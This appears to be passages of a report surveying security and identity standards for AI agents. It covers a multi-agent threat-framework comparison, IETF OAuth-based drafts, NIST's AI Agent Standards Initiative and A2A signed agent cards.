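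*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's initiative came first, with 65.3% coverage. That figure needs caution, partly because a generative AI system drafted the threats. Also, according to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category, which can't be true if 65.3% is the share of all threats covered. The percentage may instead be an average score out of three. If the lowest possible score is one, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33%.

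The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth 2.0. Its proposals for agents are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to authenticate and authorize agents using OAuth 2.0 and existing work on identifying software, without defining a new protocol. Its contributors come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, which suggests that the approach has industry support. The 6 July 2026 version is informational, not intended as a standard, and expires on 7 January 2027. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft that expires on the same day, proposes ways to keep evidence of the user's consent and to pass authority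 through several agents. Cruz's proposal for task limits in tokens was meant to become a standard, but the February version expired on 6 August 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). One of its first documents was a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control their permissions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* describes the paper as outlining a potential demonstration project, with public comments open until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work isn't binding but often influences what regulators expect and what governments and companies require of suppliers.

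A2A's signed cards are further along because they are part of a released version of the protocol. But signing is optional, so a buyer who wants signed cards has to require them in the contract.
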